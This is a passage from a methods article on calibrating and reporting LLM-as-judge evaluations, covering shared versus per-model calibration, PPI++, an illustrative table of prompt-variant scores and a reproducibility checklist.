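| Raw verdicts | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
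| Corrected, one calibration for both models | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected, separate calibrations | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the raw verdicts scored it 11.5 points below Qwen. Correcting them with one calibration shared by both models widened the gap to 21.8 points, with an interval that excluded zero and wrongly favored Qwen. The judge's J was 0.53 for Qwen's answers but only 0.18 for Gemma 3's. Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the low J for Gemma 3 made the interval too wide to use.

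PPI++ is a version of prediction-powered inference that gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. It starts from the average human label for the model's calibration items and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's average on the new items and its average on the calibration items. As J approaches zero, so does this fraction, and the estimate approaches the average human label. PPI++ was the only method in the table to get the direction right in biology, though its estimate was almost nine points too high.

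The mathematics results show that a shared calibration can mislead even when the diagnostics support it. J was 0.64 and 0.67 for the two models, and the interval for the difference included zero, so a shared calibration looked reasonable. It still produced a significant difference between the models, although their true accuracies were almost equal. When accuracies are this close, even a small mismatch can determine the result.

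Fiedler studied different models under the same judge prompt, but the same arithmetic applies when the prompt varies, and the example with prompts A and B shows how large the error can be. So evaluators who compare systems under several prompts need a calibration for each combination of system and prompt, or evidence that some combinations can share a calibration.

Fiedler ends with seven recommendations for reports:

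1. State what quantity the study estimates, whether the estimate is corrected, and with which method.
2. Treat estimates for a single model and comparisons between models as separate tasks.
3. Give the size of the calibration set and say whether the models share it. Sharing needs a justification.
4. Report intervals and explain which sources of chance they include. For comparisons, keep the results for the same item together when resampling.
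5. Report sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
6. For comparisons, also report the difference in J between the models, with an interval.
7. If J is low or differs between models, make a weaker claim. Don't switch to whichever method gives the most favourable result.

### A model table and checklist

The table below shows one way to report prompts A, B and C. The invalid outputs, repeat results and interval are also invented.

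| Prompt | Items flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Invalid outputs | Verdicts changed on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.727 | 4 | 3.1% |
| B | 140 | 0.857 | 0.600 | 0.706 | 2 | 2.4% |
| C | 400 | 0.450 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 11 | 4.8% |
| Mean | 260 | 0.658 | 0.767 | 0.678 | 6 | 3.4% |
| Standard deviation between prompts | – | 0.204 | 0.153 | 0.068 | – | – |
| 95% interval for the mean | – | – | – | 0.64 to 0.72 | – | – |

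A caption for it could read:

> These scores compare one open-weight judge with human labels on 1,000 items, 200 of which are violations (the positive class). Each of the three prompt variants had one scored run and one repeat, and an invalid output counts as no flag. The mean F1 is the mean of the three F1 scores, and the standard deviation describes the spread between prompts. The interval comes from 2,000 bootstrap samples of items and applies only to these three prompts.

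The rest of the report should give enough detail for another team to repeat the evaluation:

- **Checkpoint:** the full model name and version, with the repository's revision code or a hash of the files. "Qwen3" alone could mean many models.
- **Quantization:** the number of bits per parameter and the compression method, if any, because compression can raise the invalid rate.
- **Serving software:** the program and its version, the type and number of GPUs, and whether deterministic mode was on. For a hosted model, give the provider and the dates.
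- **Decoding:** temperature, other sampling settings, seeds, the output limit, whether the judge reasoned before answering, and any restriction on the permitted labels.
- **Full prompts:** every variant word for word, including the system instruction and the chat template that formats it for the model. Explain who wrote the variants, how the team checked that they were equivalent, and how many it discarded.
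- **Counts:** the number of items in each class, prompts, and runs per prompt. For pairwise judging, say whether the judge saw both orders.
- **Invalid outputs:** the parser, the rule for retries, how the scores treat invalid outputs in each class, and the invalid rate for every prompt.
- **Averaging rule:** the formula for average F1, and for macro-F1 the formula over classes too. If the headline score comes from one prompt, explain how the team chose it and on which items.
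- **Spread:** whether the figure after ± is a standard deviation, a standard error or half of a confidence interval, and whether it covers prompts, items, repeats or a combination of these.
- **Raw data:** one row per call, with the item, prompt, run, full output and parsed verdict. Readers can then calculate a different average, score a majority vote or test another parser without running the judge again.
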